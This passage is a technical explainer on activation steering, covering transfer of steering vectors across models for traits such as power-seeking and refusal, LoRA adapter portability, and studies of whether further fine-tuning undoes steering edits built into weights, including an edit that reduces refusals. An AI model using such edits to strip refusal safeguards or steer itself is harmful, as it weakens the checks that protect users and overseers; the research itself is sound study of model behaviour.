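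Here P(target | v) is the probability of the target response with v added. In each training step, the method picks a sign d of +1 or −1 at random and minimises −log σ(dβ · m(dv)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant. This trains the vector to make the target behaviour more likely when it is added and the opposite behaviour more likely when it is subtracted.

Cao and colleagues trained such vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat with English data for traits such as power-seeking. They applied them unchanged to Vicuna 7B, which other developers had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on shared conversations, and to a Chinese version of Llama 2 7B Chat made with LoRA, for which they translated the test questions. They report strong effects on both models, but they plot the scores without stating them and don't discuss how vectors trained on those models would perform. The vectors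 therefore still worked, but it is unclear how much of their effect they kept. The Chinese model also shows that a LoRA adapter made for another purpose need not disable a vector made for the original model.

### Translating a direction between unrelated models

Models from different families may have different widths, and even at equal width the same coordinate can mean different things. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe a direction by its relation to a fixed set of prompts, called anchors. They used 300 prompts from 15 test collections:

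1. Run the anchors through a source model, record the activation at each one's last token, subtract the average and rescale each result to length 1. These vectors are the rows of a matrix Z.
2. Compute a difference-of-means vector v for the behaviour and rescale it to length 1. The product Zv lists its cosine similarity to each of the 300 anchors.
3. Average these lists over several source models to get a list c.
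4. Run the same anchors through the new model to get its own matrix Z′, and compute Z′ᵀc, a sum of the new model's anchor vectors weighted by c.

Suppose two anchors have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a source model of width 2, and (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in a new model of width 3. The direction (0.6, 0.8) in the source model has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the anchors, so the new model's vector is 0.6 · (0, 1, 0) + 0.8 · (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.6, 0.8). With real models the translation is approximate, and it can't produce directions outside the anchors' span.

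Kim and Han compared ten directions, including refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, in five model families. Directions for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the other four. The method therefore may not work on a new family.

The steering tests mainly used Mistral, with directions translated from the other four models. Raising the steering coefficient from −5 to +5 increased the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on new prompts from the original source and by 43 and 46 points on two other sets, while random vectors had almost no effect. These figures compare steering in opposite directions, so the gain over the unsteered model is smaller. In some settings the translated vector produced more refusals than Mistral's own. Neither the translated vectors for social bias nor Mistral's own had a consistent effect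 in either direction.

The method is meant for models with no labelled examples of the behaviour. But Kim and Han chose each model's layer by how well the model's own directions matched those of the other families, which requires such examples. If they did this for Mistral too, as their description suggests, the method had some help in the test that a developer with an entirely new model wouldn't have.

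### What an adapter needs

A LoRA adapter is harder to move to another model than a steering vector is. A vector needs only a residual stream of the same width and a suitable layer, whereas an adapter needs every matrix it modifies to have the same dimensions in both models. If two models of width 4,096 have MLPs of different sizes, an adapter trained on one model's MLP can't load onto the other's.

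An adapter usually loads onto another version of the same model, but its effect may change. If further training has changed W to W + ΔW and the layer's input from x to x′, the output with the old adapter is

(W + ΔW)x′ + BAx′

If the new version represents false claims along a different direction in x′, an adapter that acts only on false claims may fail to act on them or may act on the wrong inputs. A constant vector avoids this problem, although the later layers may still respond to it differently. An adapter that adds nearly the same direction for every input, like several that Wang and colleagues examined, should behave more like a constant vector.

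None of the transfer experiments by Sinii, Cao, Kim and their colleagues included an adapter, so we can't tell from them which method loses more of its effect when transferred. The donor–recipient measure would work for both methods. A researcher could train an adapter and a vector on each version of a model, match their gains on that version, and then apply each to the other version.

Anchor projection has no simple equivalent for adapters because it translates a single direction in the residual stream. A rank-8 adapter has eight input and eight output directions for every matrix it modifies, and some of these lie inside the attention block or the MLP rather than in the residual stream. For an unrelated model, the practical choice is to train a new adapter on the same examples.

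### Training a model that already contains the steering

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested what happens when others go on training a steered model. They built steering into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, by weakening or strengthening the part of certain layers' output that lies along a chosen direction. One edit reduced refusals and the other made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights on ordinary data and measured

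share kept = (original − after training) / (original − steered)

where each term is the refusal rate or the answer length.

After supervised fine-tuning, the edit against refusal retained 31% of its effect on average and the edit for short answers retained 73%. The training data probably explain part of the difference, since about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, which worked directly against the first edit, while few examples contradicted the second. But the data can't explain all of it, because three models kept the short answers completely while the other two lost them mostly or entirely, and those two had also retained the least of the edit against refusal. Both edits retained almost all of their effect after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that training used different data and settings, so the comparison isn't evidence that either kind of training preserves edits better.

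Training reversed at most 0.79% of an edit to the weights, even in models whose behaviour had returned to normal. It changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random directions, but not in the way that would undo the edit. The models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Inspecting the weights therefore can't confirm that steering still works, and the developer has to test the behaviour again after any training.

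A developer who adds the vector with a hook can compute a new one after each round of training. Glass and colleagues recommend this where possible, but it doesn't help a developer who hands over the weights and can't control how others run the model.

The experiments don't show whether a behaviour learned through LoRA would last longer. Glass and colleagues trained all the weights and did not include models fine-tuned to show the same behaviour. A direct test would shorten the answers of two copies of one model equally, one with a built-in steering edit and the other with a merged LoRA adapter. The test would then train both copies on the same data, once without long answers and once with a small share of them. Training a third, unmodified copy in the same way would show how much the training alone changes answer length.
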